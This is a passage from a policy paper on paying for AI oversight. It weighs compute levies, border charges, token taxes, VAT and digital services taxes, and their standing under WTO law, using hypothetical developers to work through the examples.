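The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, which have an annex on estimating training compute, are narrower. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including pre-training (the first and usually the largest stage), synthetic data and fine-tuning. That works for deciding which models need safety rules, but a border charge based on the same count would miss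 the compute used in failed experiments, which don't update any model that is sold.

Burton, Windorf and Ye (2026) point out in *Border Carbon Adjustments* that an authority can count emissions by product, facility, company, sector or country. Counting by company suits AI best. Each year, the authority would add up all the compute a developer used for research and training, apply the levy rate and multiply by the share of that year's AI sales made in participating states. It would not have to decide which model an experiment belonged to, or guess how many tokens a model will sell before it retires. Counting by company would also defeat the AI version of resource shuffling, in which a developer sells a model trained with little compute in participating states and one trained with much more compute elsewhere.

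A developer that trains for a year before selling anything would owe nothing that year, so the authority would need to carry the compute forward until sales begin. It would also need to calculate the cost of the compute from FLOP or chip-hours and a published market rate. Otherwise Alder could halve its bill by renting chips from its own subsidiary in the haven at half the going rate.

Another company may do the later fine-tuning. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Companies that cannot find out the original figure use fallback thresholds, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A levy with the same rule would let a company in a haven do $300 million of work on a $1 billion model without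 paying the levy. Charging for all fine-tuning above the size threshold, with credit for any levy already paid on the original model, would close that gap. Pomerleau describes a similar system for carbon, proposed by the think tank Resources for the Future. Each firm would pass on its suppliers' cumulative emissions, much as a VAT invoice passes on tax.

### Checking the figures in a haven

Under CBAM, an accredited verifier visits the steelworks. The equivalent for AI is to check the data centre's own records. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for token taxes in *Position*. They note that large cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference, and they want these companies to act as independent checks on AI developers.

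The method works when a developer rents its chips from another company. If Alder owns the data centre, it is certifying its own figures. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, but its certification would still not be independent. The haven may also refuse to admit inspectors, and a government that attracts developers by staying out of the levy has little reason to help collect it.

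An authority can still calculate an upper limit on the value of the compute from the number of chips. A site with 100,000 H100s, at $2.40 per chip-hour, provides at most $2.1 billion of compute in a year. If Alder has the whole site and reports $400 million of training, the auditor can ask what the remaining compute was used for. Alder will probably answer that it was used to serve customers, which is hard to disprove from outside. If the home levy covers inference as well as training, the authority can count every chip-hour and doesn't have to settle the question. It would give a credit for any levy already paid on the compute in a participating state.

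### Default values

Some developers will refuse to report, so the authority will need a default value for them. CBAM's country averages would mean little for AI, since a haven may host only two or three large developers.

Pomerleau discusses the alternative of treating an import as if domestic producers had made it. Jennifer Hillman, a former member of the WTO's Appellate Body, thinks the legally safest approach is to assume the predominant domestic method of production. For AI, the authority would assume that a foreign developer used as much compute as domestic developers used for models of similar ability and age. Age matters because training methods improve, so reaching the same ability takes less compute each year.

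Suppose the default is $1.5 billion and 30% of a developer's sales are in participating states. A developer that spent $1 billion saves $3 million by reporting, while one that spent $3 billion saves $9 million by not reporting. If the default were an average, the developers that used the most compute would always choose it over reporting, so it should be close to the largest amount that any home developer spent that year. Only a developer that outspent all of them would then gain by not reporting. But a higher default looks more like a penalty on foreigners.

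### Who owes the money

Customs officers can hold a coil of steel until the importer pays, but an AI model doesn't pass through customs. Alder can send its model's answers to European customers over the internet, or copy the model as a single file to its own servers in Frankfurt. If it copies the file, European customers buy from a German subsidiary and import nothing.

Proposals to put customs duties on digital products have run into the same difficulty. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a paper for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists what officials would have to do in practice: identify the product, value it, decide when it is imported, work out where it came from and design a way to collect the duty. The African Continental Free Trade Area has started to address origin, because its digital protocol gives duty-free treatment only to products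 that meet its origin rules. The origin of a model trained in Abu Dhabi, fine-tuned in Dublin and served from Frankfurt is not obvious.

Most of these problems disappear if the charge applies to sales of AI services to customers in participating states, wherever the model runs. The seller owes the charge unless it can show that the developer has already paid the levy on the compute. A foreign seller with no local office could appoint a representative, as a foreign importer must under CBAM, or its business customers could report their purchases. If the seller refuses to pay, the authority has no goods to seize, so its strongest sanction is to block the service or payments to the seller.

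Under CBAM, importers can also deduct carbon prices paid abroad, so a haven might introduce its own levy to let companies there claim the deduction. Pomerleau warns that recognising foreign carbon prices encourages other governments to raise theirs and collect money that would otherwise go to the importing country. For AI, this could help the participating states. If the haven charged 2% on all compute, Alder would pay $20 million there, deduct $6 million at the border and have had no reason to move. A haven would prefer to charge only for models sold to participating states, but rules like CBAM's would not recognise a price that applies only to exports. The money would still go to the haven's treasury, so the participating states might allow the deduction only for payments into their common fund.

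### Open-weight models and models kept in-house

Suppose Birch, the developer outside the participating states, spends $1 billion on a model and publishes its weights. Birch owes no charge because it sells nothing. Cloud companies will sell access to the model, and other users will run it on their own machines.

The best available fix is to charge the cloud companies that host the model. A host cannot know the model's worldwide sales, so it would pay a flat rate, for example 0.2% of what it charges for access. A host that earns $50 million a year from open-weight models would owe $100,000. This fix has two drawbacks: hosts would pay for training they did not carry out, and the authority would have to collect from many small taxpayers unless it exempted them.

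No one has found a good way to apply the charge to people who run the model themselves, and Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models among the open problems in taxing AI. If a user rents chips in a participating state, a levy on compute at the data centre would still tax the inference but not the training.

The loss of revenue should be small, because companies publish their models for other reasons, and no developer would give away a model that could earn $3 billion in participating states to avoid a $6 million charge. The gap matters more for oversight, because the authority would collect little from the developers whose models are hardest to control after release.

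Counting by company also covers some models that never go on sale. If Alder keeps its best model for its own research and sells a weaker one, the compute for both goes into the total. But a trading firm in a haven that uses a model only to pick investments has no AI sales, so its share s is zero and it pays nothing. The authority could count all of a company's sales in participating states, but then a drug company that trained its own model would pay a compute charge on its medicines, which would be much more intrusive and harder to defend. A condition on chip exports would reach firms that sell no AI better, since it applies to the data centre and does not depend on sales.

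### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can come close to the teacher's ability with far less compute.

Suppose Alder spends $1 billion on a teacher that it never sells and $50 million on a student that it does. If the authority counted only the student, the import charge would fall from $6.3 million to $300,000. The EU guidelines avoid this problem for safety rules by counting the original model's compute as well as the compute for the distillation, according to Technology's Legal Edge. A levy needs company-wide counting instead, so that the teacher enters the total only once. If one teacher trained five students, the EU method would count its $1 billion five times. That does no harm when checking whether each model passes a threshold, but under a levy Alder would be charged for the same teacher five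 times.

Charging for the teacher model's compute is harder when the teacher belongs to another company. Birch might pay Alder $10 million for outputs to train on. If Alder has paid the levy, the price of those outputs already includes it, and Birch should owe nothing more for them. If the teacher was made by an outside developer that pays no levy, the authority could assign Birch a share of the teacher's compute in proportion to what Birch paid. If the developer's sales of the teacher's outputs totaled $10 billion, Birch's share would be 0.1%, or $1 million of compute, and the charge on it would be $6,000. Birch would still owe only about $300,000 for a model that might rival Alder's.

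This result is correct for a tax on compute, because Birch used less of it, but it is awkward for a levy meant to pay for inspectors, since a strong model needs inspection however little it cost to make. A fixed fee for each model above a certain ability would deal with this better than any adjustment to the compute figures.

Developers could also abuse the rule by putting the teacher model in a separate company in a haven, which would sell the model's outputs cheaply to a sister company. Treating companies under common control as one would stop the simplest versions of this. Birch could also distil from a model without its owner's permission, and would then be unlikely to declare it. To detect this, the auditor would have to inspect the training data, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. CBAM has a similar unsolved gap in its treatment of scrap metal.

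### Products that contain AI

A foreign software company may buy AI services from Birch and use them in accounting software it sells in participating states. The charge would not cover the AI in that software, just as CBAM's original list did not cover the steel in a shelf.

Burton and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested a border charge on complex finished products, and that a charge on basic materials is easier to administer. With AI, it is also hard to decide what to count. For example, Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce ordinary search results is AI-related if those results later help to train a model.

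At low rates, it is best to leave these products out of the charge. If the software company spends 10% of its revenue on AI, an import charge of 0.2% would add costs equal to 0.02% of its revenue, far below the EU's 5% test. If another $1 billion of Alder's sales reached participating states inside other companies' products, the states would lose $2 million. If they counted all research compute, the rate on AI services would be 2% and the loss would be $20 million. Large software companies might then be worth including.

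A phone with a model installed at the factory is a different case, because the maker sells both together and the model may never contact a server. The authority could set a fixed amount per device. The phone is a good, so WTO rules on goods would apply to that part of the charge.

### WTO law on services

Access to a model over the internet is usually treated as a service, so the relevant treaty is the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Some of its differences from the agreement on goods help an AI levy, and one hurts it.

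**National treatment**, the duty to treat foreign suppliers no worse than similar domestic ones, applies only in the sectors that each member has listed, and members can attach limits. Many developing countries made few commitments on cross-border services, as Jose notes, so they have more freedom to charge. Rich countries mostly made broad commitments on computer services in the 1990s. No tribunal has ruled on whether those commitments cover access to an AI model, but old commitments can cover new technology. In 2005 the Appellate Body held that an American commitment on recreational services included online gambling, although the United States said it had never intended this.

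A foreign developer would struggle to show that the import charge breaks this duty. In the example, Alder pays $20 million if it trains at home and $6 million if it trains in a haven, so it pays less for the foreign-trained model. The charge is most open to challenge if its default values are high, as is CBAM. A threshold could also make it open to challenge. Cipollini (2025) argues that digital services taxes, which apply to the revenue of large online companies, may discriminate in practice even where their wording is neutral. If the participating states had no developer above the threshold, every company that paid would be foreign.

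**Most-favoured-nation treatment**, which applies to nearly all services, forbids discrimination between foreign countries. The AI charge would fall on models from havens but exempt those from other participating states, where developers have already paid. In the closest precedent, Panama challenged Argentina's stricter tax rules for services from countries that Argentina did not regard as cooperating on tax transparency. *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* treats the case as a test of how far the treaty's exceptions can justify action against foreign suppliers.

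In 2016 the Appellate Body overturned the finding of discrimination because the lower panel had treated the services as alike without showing that Argentina distinguished between them only by origin. An AI charge would therefore be safer if it depended on whether the developer had paid the levy and opened its records, rather than on a list of countries.

The GATS lacks the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources that CBAM's defenders rely on. Beyer (2016) examines the three GATS exceptions that are relevant to taxes. One covers the fair and effective collection of direct taxes, meaning taxes on income or capital, so a levy on compute would probably not qualify. Another covers differences in treatment that result from double-taxation agreements, and it would not help either. The third allows measures necessary to make people comply with domestic laws that themselves respect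 the GATS. Participating states could argue under it that developers would evade the home levy without a border charge. They could also invoke the exception for protecting human life or health, but a charge that pays for inspectors protects people only indirectly.

The GATS does not specify which country may tax what. Mavroidis (2020), in *Digital Taxes, Tax Discrimination and Trade in Services*, calls jurisdiction its "missing link". This gap matters for the choice between charging sL and charging the full L. Charging sL taxes 30% of the compute, the share that corresponds to customers in participating states. Charging L also taxes work done abroad for customers who live abroad, which would give a foreign government a stronger complaint.

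Export rebates are easier to defend for services than for steel. The WTO's subsidies agreement bans export subsidies for goods, although a footnote lets governments refund taxes that domestic buyers would have borne, up to the amount of the tax. The agreement does not cover services, and the GATS only commits members to negotiate about subsidies. Alder's $14 million refund would therefore not break any WTO ban on export subsidies.

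A ruling on any of this could take years and, as with CBAM, might never become final. Cipollini finds it paradoxical that the United States disabled the Appellate Body, the institution best placed to rule against the digital taxes Washington objects to.

### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998, WTO members promised not to impose customs duties on "electronic transmissions". They renewed the promise at most of their ministerial conferences, and it lasted almost 28 years. Jose describes it as politically significant but unenforceable through the WTO's dispute system, because it was never part of the treaties.

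The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed in March 2026 at the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States first wanted to make it permanent, then accepted an extension to the end of 2030. According to the American ambassador's statement to the WTO, *WTO General Council Meeting* (Barloon, 2026), 164 members supported the compromise and two did not. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) names the two as Brazil and Turkey. Brazil had wanted the usual two-year extension. Turkey said in May that it would not block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council still ended its October meeting without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

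Members never agreed on what the promise covered. India, South Africa and Indonesia argued that it protected the transmission but not its content, so a country could still charge duty on a downloaded film. Some scholars read it as covering digital versions of things that people once bought on paper or disc. The United States, Japan and many others thought it covered everything sent over the internet. The EU held that transmissions can include services, which do not bear customs duties anyway.

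Only Indonesia is known to have prepared for such duties. It created a zero-rate tariff line for software and other digital goods in 2018 and later promised the United States that it would remove the line.

Several narrower agreements have replaced the general promise:

- The United States and 18 other members, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Norway, agreed not to charge each other such duties from 8 May 2026, The Nation (Thailand) reported. Jose counted 23 members later that month.
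- A group of 67 members is bringing an agreement on electronic commerce into force among themselves, with a permanent ban on the duties. Other members have blocked it from becoming part of WTO rules. In July the United States said it "is not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the Americans also objected to the WTO's director-general acting as the agreement's depositary, while the EU defended her right to do so, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports.
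- The United States has obtained digital-trade promises from individual partners, partly by threatening tariffs on other goods. Several of these deals include a permanent ban on duties on electronic transmissions.

All three sets of promises use the widest definition, which covers both the transmission and its content. Norway, which has asked for an international agency to oversee advanced AI, belongs to the American-led group and could not put a customs duty on an American model without breaking its promise.

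Georgetown Law's *Digital Services Taxes under International Trade Law* reports a general consensus that the old promise applied only to formal customs duties. Under that reading, it would not cover an internal tax. In a 2009 case about Chinese charges on car parts, the Appellate Body held that a charge is a customs duty if the obligation to pay arises at the moment of importation and because of it. A charge that arises when a company sells AI services to a customer, and that domestic developers also face, looks much more like an internal tax. Jose raises the possibility that a duty on transmissions cannot be charged at the border at all, and would in practice be a tax on consumption or sales.

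Participating states should therefore avoid calling the measure an import charge in their laws and keep customs officials out of it. These steps would not exempt them from bilateral deals with the United States, some of which also restrict digital services taxes and require equal treatment for American digital products. Jose warns that a country may have given up more freedom in these deals than in an ordinary trade agreement, because some of them lack the usual exceptions. A state that has signed one might have to renegotiate with the United States before it could charge an American developer anything.

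## Token taxes collected where AI is used

A token tax applies to the sale of a model's output, so unlike a border charge on training compute, it doesn't depend on records from a data centre whose government may refuse to admit inspectors. Irwin and colleagues, machine-learning researchers at Oxford, presented a detailed design at the ICML conference in 2026. They want the revenue to replace taxes on wages, which would shrink if AI took over many jobs, but participating states could use the same method to pay for oversight.

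### A percentage of the bill

Under the proposal, an AI company pays a percentage of what it bills for tokens to the government of the country where the customer receives the bill. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills $1 owes 10 cents, and the customer pays $1.10 if the company passes on the whole tax. Argentina collects the tax on a customer billed in Argentina, even if the model runs in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

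The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a person who subscribes to a chatbot would pay it but a company that buys one for its business would not. AI companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt, to protect small firms. Irwin and colleagues would let the rate vary between model families and between languages. A tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can produce more tokens from a sentence in one language than from its translation into another.

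### Three stages of audit

Only the AI company can see everything its model generates, so it could report fewer tokens to the tax office than it bills customers for. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company whose chips run the model check the reports. It would audit in three stages, moving to the next only if the previous one failed.

An audit would start with a black-box count, which uses the cloud company's logs and does not look inside the model. Suppose a developer charges $1 per million tokens, bills a customer for a million and reports 800,000. At a 10% tax, it would pay 8 cents instead of the 10 it owes, and independent logs should show the difference. But tokens are hard to count reliably. A tokenizer can split the same text in several valid ways, so the developer can report the smallest count on its tax return. It can also secretly run a cheaper model than the one the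 customer chose. Many models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer, which neither the customer nor the auditor sees.

If the count fails, the auditor would use a norm-based rate, an approach Norway has applied to oil companies. An independent commission would publish the average number of tokens each type of model uses for a reply. If the average is 1,000 and the developer answered 1,000 requests, it would owe tax on a million tokens even if it reported fewer. This method has the same weakness as CBAM's default values, because a developer whose replies average 3,000 tokens would gain by failing the count.

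The last resort is a white-box audit, in which the developer must show outside auditors how its model generates text. The audit would settle the token count but could expose trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved black-box counting or norm rates, so a token tax introduced today would need white-box audits from the start.

Much of this seems unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill. A tax office could check invoices and payments, as it does for VAT, without counting tokens, and a developer that overstated its token count to a customer would raise its own tax along with the bill. Counting matters mainly where tokens have no price of their own, as in a free chatbot funded by advertising or AI features bundled with office software. A developer might also sell tokens cheaply to its own subsidiary. Rep. Greg Casar's bill partly deals with these cases through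 an alternative charge on AI revenue, which also covers certain transactions with affiliated companies, as Osmonbekov reports.

### Why imports need no separate charge

In the earlier example, Alder, the developer based in the participating states, had $3 billion of sales there and owed $20 million under a 2% levy on its $1 billion training run. A token tax of 0.67% on those sales would raise the same $20 million. Alder would owe it wherever it trained, so moving to a haven would save nothing, whereas moving saved it $14 million under the import charge on compute with no export rebate. Birch, the developer outside the participating states, would pay the same 0.67% on its sales in those states. Neither developer would owe the tax on sales to other countries, so exports would need no refund.

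Irwin and colleagues take seriously the objection that taxes drive innovative companies abroad, citing evidence that such companies tend to move to countries with lower rates. But that evidence concerns taxes on income and profits, which a company can reduce by moving its head office. Moving would not reduce a tax based on the customer's location.

The tax loses this advantage if the law charges domestic providers instead of sales to domestic customers. The tax would then apply to Alder's bills but not Birch's, creating the subsidy for foreign inference that critics of token taxes warn about. Rep. Greg Casar's office describes his bill as a tax on large AI companies. Whether the bill would exempt foreign inference depends on how it treats foreign companies with American customers.

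### Moving the servers in a simulated economy

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, used a simulation in June 2026 to test whether moving AI servers abroad would defeat a tax on the customer's side. The simulated country has 2,000 households, a business sector and a government. People work alongside robots in routine jobs and alongside AI in cognitive jobs. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value added by the cognitive part of the economy, or about 13% of national output. Wossnig has in mind a country like Britain, which pays American or Chinese companies for its AI.

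At first all the AI compute is inside the country. Wossnig then cut the home share in steps to 20% and compared three taxes:

| Tax | Revenue with all compute at home | Revenue with 20% at home |
|---|---|---|
| 10% levy on AI revenue in the country | about 3.7% of output | about 3.7% of output |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee | about 3.9% of output | about 3.9% of output |
| Corporate tax | almost nothing | almost nothing |

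Corporate tax fails in Wossnig's importing country because companies deduct the licence fee from their profits and competition removes the rest of the profit. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, prefers taxing the profits from AI to withdrawing tax breaks from data centres. That approach may suit the country where the AI companies are resident, once they make a profit, but the importing country would have almost no profit to tax.

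The figure stays at 3.7% because the levy applies to AI value sold in the country, wherever the servers are. Wossnig acknowledges that this follows from how the tax is defined. The result still counters the claim that any AI tax will drive its own base abroad, but it does not show whether companies would pay.

In Wossnig's model, a 10% levy raises 3.7% of output. This requires taxed activity worth 37% of output, far more than any country spends on AI today, so the figure is not a forecast. Wossnig assumes that automation becomes almost complete on a fixed schedule, that the economy always runs at full capacity, and that AI companies, which now lose money, earn large and lasting profits. The basic version of the model leaves out trade in goods. Wossnig also assumes that the government can collect the levy and that no other government retaliates, neither of which a group of participating states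 could take for granted.

Wossnig then let the foreign owner respond to the taxes. When the owner could book part of the licence fee in a low-tax country, revenue from the full set of taxes fell from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. The levy therefore has to be charged on sales to customers, whichever subsidiary signs the contract. In a separate test, the owner supplied less AI as taxes rose. Output settled at about 78% of its untaxed level, and revenue was 5 to 25% lower than without the response. Revenue still rose with the tax rate up to 40%. Wossnig limited the damage the tax could do in each period, so the test does not rule out a rate at which revenue starts to fall.

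### Is a token worth taxing?

The commentator Dave Friedman, whose arguments Wossnig sets out, objects that a token is an accounting unit that the provider defines, not a measure of value or work. A company that rewrites its tokenizer so that the same text makes 800,000 tokens instead of a million cuts its per-token tax by a fifth without changing its service. Token prices also fall quickly, by roughly 200-fold a year on Friedman's figure, presumably for a fixed level of ability. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is 10% of a $1 price, but it would be 2,000% if the price fell to half a cent.

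A tax set as a percentage of the bill largely avoids both problems. Rewriting the tokenizer changes the tax only if it changes what customers pay, and the tax falls as prices fall. But revenue then depends on total spending. If prices fell 200-fold and use grew 50-fold, the tax would raise a quarter as much, while the inspectors' salaries would stay the same. Participating states might have to adjust the rate each year to meet a fixed budget.

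This also weakens one of Irwin and colleagues' arguments for taxing tokens instead of FLOP. Suppose a model uses half as many FLOP as before to write the same 1,000 tokens of website code. They point out that a FLOP tax would halve, although the code displaces just as much human work, while a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but the tax they propose would also halve if competition forced the developer to pass on the saving.

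A percentage token tax due where the customer is would be close to an AI revenue tax or a digital services tax, although Ramzanali lists the three as separate options. Wossnig prefers a share of AI revenue on the grounds that the lasting profit comes from the model and the brand, not from the number of tokens. The simulation does not include tokens, so it could not test Friedman's complaints about tokenizers and prices. For an oversight levy, the states could tax AI sales and use token counts only for services with no separate price.

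Changing the unit that is taxed would still miss people who run open-weight models on their own chips, since they receive no bill. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that can produce proof of what it has run. Their proposal would also need a way to find out which companies use AI in place of workers. Such a register would require much of the same monitoring as a levy on compute, so it would bring back the inspections that a token tax was supposed to avoid.

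### Taxing consumption or compute

Many economists would keep any AI tax away from data centres and training runs. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe a first stage in which AI does much of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In their model, the most a government can raise from a tax on labour, as a share of output, is:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

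Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people change their working hours when their pay changes. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 52% of output when capital receives 30% of income, and under 10% when capital receives 90%.

Governments would then have to rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax takes the same share of spending this year and next, so it gives people no reason to save less. Korinek and Lockwood count a token tax on final use as a consumption tax, and think states could collect it through VAT or sales taxes. But a compute tax raises the cost of investment, and they reserve it for a second stage, when AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption.

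The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that compute is an input to drug discovery, fraud detection and much else, so a tax on it raises the price of everything made with it. The argument rests on a standard result in tax theory by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, that governments should tax final goods, not inputs. Albrecht also expects a compute tax in the United States alone to push training to Canada or the Gulf, and doubts that a legislature could distinguish a chip training a language model from one rendering a video game.

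A business exemption follows from the same theory, but it removes much of the tax base. Albrecht says that a token tax with this exemption is an ordinary sales tax or VAT on consumer AI services. If businesses bought 70% of the $3 billion that Alder sells in the participating states, the exemption would leave $900 million, and the rate needed to raise $20 million would rise from 0.67% to 2.2%. VAT can relieve businesses because it still taxes what they sell, such as an accountant's services. A separate token tax would not reach that later sale, because the accountant's client buys advice, not tokens.

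At the low rates needed to fund oversight, the exemption is hard to justify. Albrecht notes that the economic damage from a tax grows with the square of its rate. By that rule, a 0.1% tax does about one ten-thousandth of the damage of a 10% tax on the same sales and raises about a hundredth of the money. According to Leddy, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warn that a tax on AI would probably slow its adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt. Inspectors and testing laboratories cost far less than dealing with the debt would.

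Korinek and Lockwood also leave out taxes meant to change behaviour or make developers pay for harm, including existential risk. They therefore rank consumption taxes above compute taxes only as ways to fund a welfare state, which does not settle who should pay for inspecting dangerous training runs. Albrecht does consider harm, but replies that cheaper compute may benefit so many other people that governments should subsidise it instead of taxing it. Albrecht also distrusts such arguments, whether for taxes or subsidies, because people can use them to support almost any policy.

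### One country acting alone

The British think tank IPPR published Ben Ansell's paper on tax reform in August 2026, and IPPR's *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* (2026) calls the paper's proposal an "international AI token tax". Ansell fears that a purely British tax would handicap service firms that use AI, but the size of the handicap would depend on the rate. A consultancy that spends 5% of its revenue on AI would lose 0.5% of revenue to a 10% token tax, which might matter in a close bid for a contract, but 0.005% to a 0.1% tax.

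Ansell's other objection is harder to answer. Most leading models come from the United States and China, so Britain would have to ask foreign companies for continuous audits "for British fiscal needs", in the paper's words as quoted by The National. The three-stage audit would not help much, because the cloud company doing the checking might well be foreign too. Auditing sales is less intrusive than auditing tokens, since Britain would need only the company's receipts from British customers, but a seller with no British office could still withhold them. The paper warns that levies on compute, measured in FLOP, could also be difficult to design and collect, according to City AM's *State pension set to pile pain on next generation of taxpayers*.

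Irwin and colleagues expect the United States to resist as well, and recommend that willing countries act together. They point to the EU, which adopted its data-protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. Sellers lose more by staying out of a large market, but they may still withhold or misreport their figures.

### What a charge on use would miss

If Birch spends $1 billion training a model in a haven and sells it only there, the participating states would collect nothing under either a token tax or the import charge on compute. Only a condition attached to the chips could apply to that training run.

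Alder would pay no token tax on a model it keeps for its own research, even if it trained the model at home, where a levy on compute would still apply. Under the design by Irwin and colleagues, treating that use as a sale would not make it taxable, because research is a business use, which is exempt. A developer that sold only to other businesses would also pay no token tax, however large its training runs.

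The tax would also raise money late, and according to a model's popularity rather than its danger. Inspectors need to see a training run while it is happening, but the tax starts only when customers begin to pay, perhaps a year later. A chatbot of modest ability with 100 million subscribers would then bring in far more than a model that could help design a weapon but has few customers. The tax would give inspectors sales figures, whereas a compute levy would give them a list of large training runs.

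Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a token tax with a tax on FLOP. Participating states could raise most of the money from sales and add a small charge on training, mainly to make developers report their training runs. Developers could still avoid the charge by training in a haven. At a rate of 0.1%, few would have reason to move just to avoid it, but a developer that wanted to avoid inspection would have a stronger motive.

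## VAT and digital services taxes on foreign providers

A tax on AI sales works only if foreign sellers pay it, including those with no local office. Since 2003 the EU has collected VAT on downloads and online services from companies with no office in any member state. Several countries have since added digital services taxes (DSTs), which take a few percent of the revenue that large online companies earn from local users. Both taxes depend on where the customer is, and the big companies pay both. But the United States has threatened tariffs of up to 100% in response to DSTs.

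### How the EU collects VAT from a seller abroad

A company outside the EU that sells electronic services to European consumers can register online for VAT with the tax office of any one member state. It needs no local office or representative. Every three months it files one return listing its sales in each country and makes one payment. The tax office it chose then sends the other countries their shares.

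The seller charges VAT at the rate of the customer's country. A chatbot subscription priced at €20 before tax costs €23.80 in Germany, where VAT is 19%, and €25.40 in Hungary, where it is 27%. To decide which rate applies, the seller needs two pieces of evidence that agree, such as the customer's billing address, IP address, bank account location or SIM card country code. A German customer who uses a VPN to appear to be in Luxembourg changes only the IP address.

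AI subscriptions fall under these rules. EU law treats a service as electronic if it is delivered over the internet, is essentially automated and needs very little human involvement, and a chatbot meets these conditions. If the customer subscribes through an app store, the store normally owes the VAT, so the tax office has fewer sellers to pursue. No VAT is due on a free chatbot because it has no price.

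Sales to businesses work differently. If a German manufacturer buys €1 million of model access from Birch, the developer outside the participating states, Birch charges no VAT. The manufacturer reports €190,000 of VAT on its own return and deducts the same amount, so the state collects nothing at that point and taxes the manufacturer's products later. Banks and hospitals can't deduct all of the VAT because their own services are mostly exempt.

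According to the European Commission, VAT receipts through the one-stop system exceeded €30 billion for 2024. Most of that came from EU-based sellers and from parcels, so the total is weak evidence of how fully foreign sellers of digital services comply.

EU VAT on digital services was also origin-based until the end of 2014. A seller based in one member state charged its home rate to consumers in all the others. Luxembourg had the lowest standard rate, 15%, and Amazon and Apple's iTunes both sold to the rest of Europe from there. A download priced at €10 before tax cost €11.50 from Luxembourg and €12.50 from a seller in Sweden. Since January 2015 the rate in the customer's country has applied wherever the seller is, so a sales company in Luxembourg no longer saves any VAT. An AI levy that depended on where sellers book their sales would probably lead them to book those sales in low-rate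 states too.

### Britain's digital services tax

Besides collecting VAT, European governments wanted to tax what American technology companies earn from users in their countries. But tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Digital services taxes (DSTs) avoid the treaties by taxing revenue instead of profit.

Britain's DST, introduced in April 2020, takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. A group pays only if these activities bring in more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million in Britain, and the first £25 million of British revenue is exempt. A group with £525 million of British revenue therefore owes 2% of £500 million, or £10 million.

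| Financial year | Receipts |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £380 million |
| 2022–23 | £576 million |
| 2023–24 | £678 million |
| 2024–25 | £808 million |
| 2025–26 | £944 million |

The last figure comes from HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, as reported in Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), and the earlier ones are from the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). At a 2% rate, receipts of £944 million imply about £47 billion of taxed revenue. Only 32 companies paid the tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026).

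Collection has gone better than the Treasury expected. It forecast £275 million for 2021–22, partly because it assumed that some companies would arrange their affairs to pay less. The review says HMRC has found no avoidance or fraud, and that foreign headquarters have caused no extra difficulty. A tax on revenue is harder to avoid than a tax on profit, because a company can't reduce the bill by inflating its costs. HMRC spent £6.3 million setting up the tax.

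HMRC has not had to deal with a company that refuses to pay the digital services tax. In 2022 the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* noted that the number of groups possibly in scope had grown from 31 to 101. It also recommended a contingency plan for businesses outside Britain that fail to engage. HMRC now has such plans but has never used them. The companies that pay are mostly well known, with British offices and a lot of British business to lose. A developer that had moved to a haven to avoid inspection might not pay.

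A chatbot subscription doesn't fit any of the three categories in Britain's digital services tax, although a chatbot that searches the web comes close to one of them, search engines. Parliament would probably have to add a fourth category to cover AI.

### Kenya's small receipts

In 2021 Kenya introduced a 1.5% DST on foreign providers such as streaming platforms, ride-hailing apps and online marketplaces. It raised only $5 million in 2024. That December the government replaced it with a tax that treats 10% of a foreign provider's revenue as profit and taxes that at 30%, which comes to 3% of revenue. The two taxes together raised $12 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, or about a hundredth of the British receipts.

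Human Rights Watch argues that governments acting alone struggle to enforce such taxes. Kenya is also a much smaller market, which must account for a large part of the gap. If nearly all the $12 million came in at 3%, foreign providers declared about $400 million of Kenyan revenue. The British tax covers roughly $65 billion, about 160 times as much, though Britain's economy is only about thirty times the size of Kenya's. The difference suggests that a poorer state should not expect much money from an AI levy on foreign sellers, even at a higher rate than Britain's. It doesn't prove that companies are hiding sales in Kenya, because Kenyans have less to spend online and the two taxes cover different services.

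### Why DSTs cause more trouble than VAT

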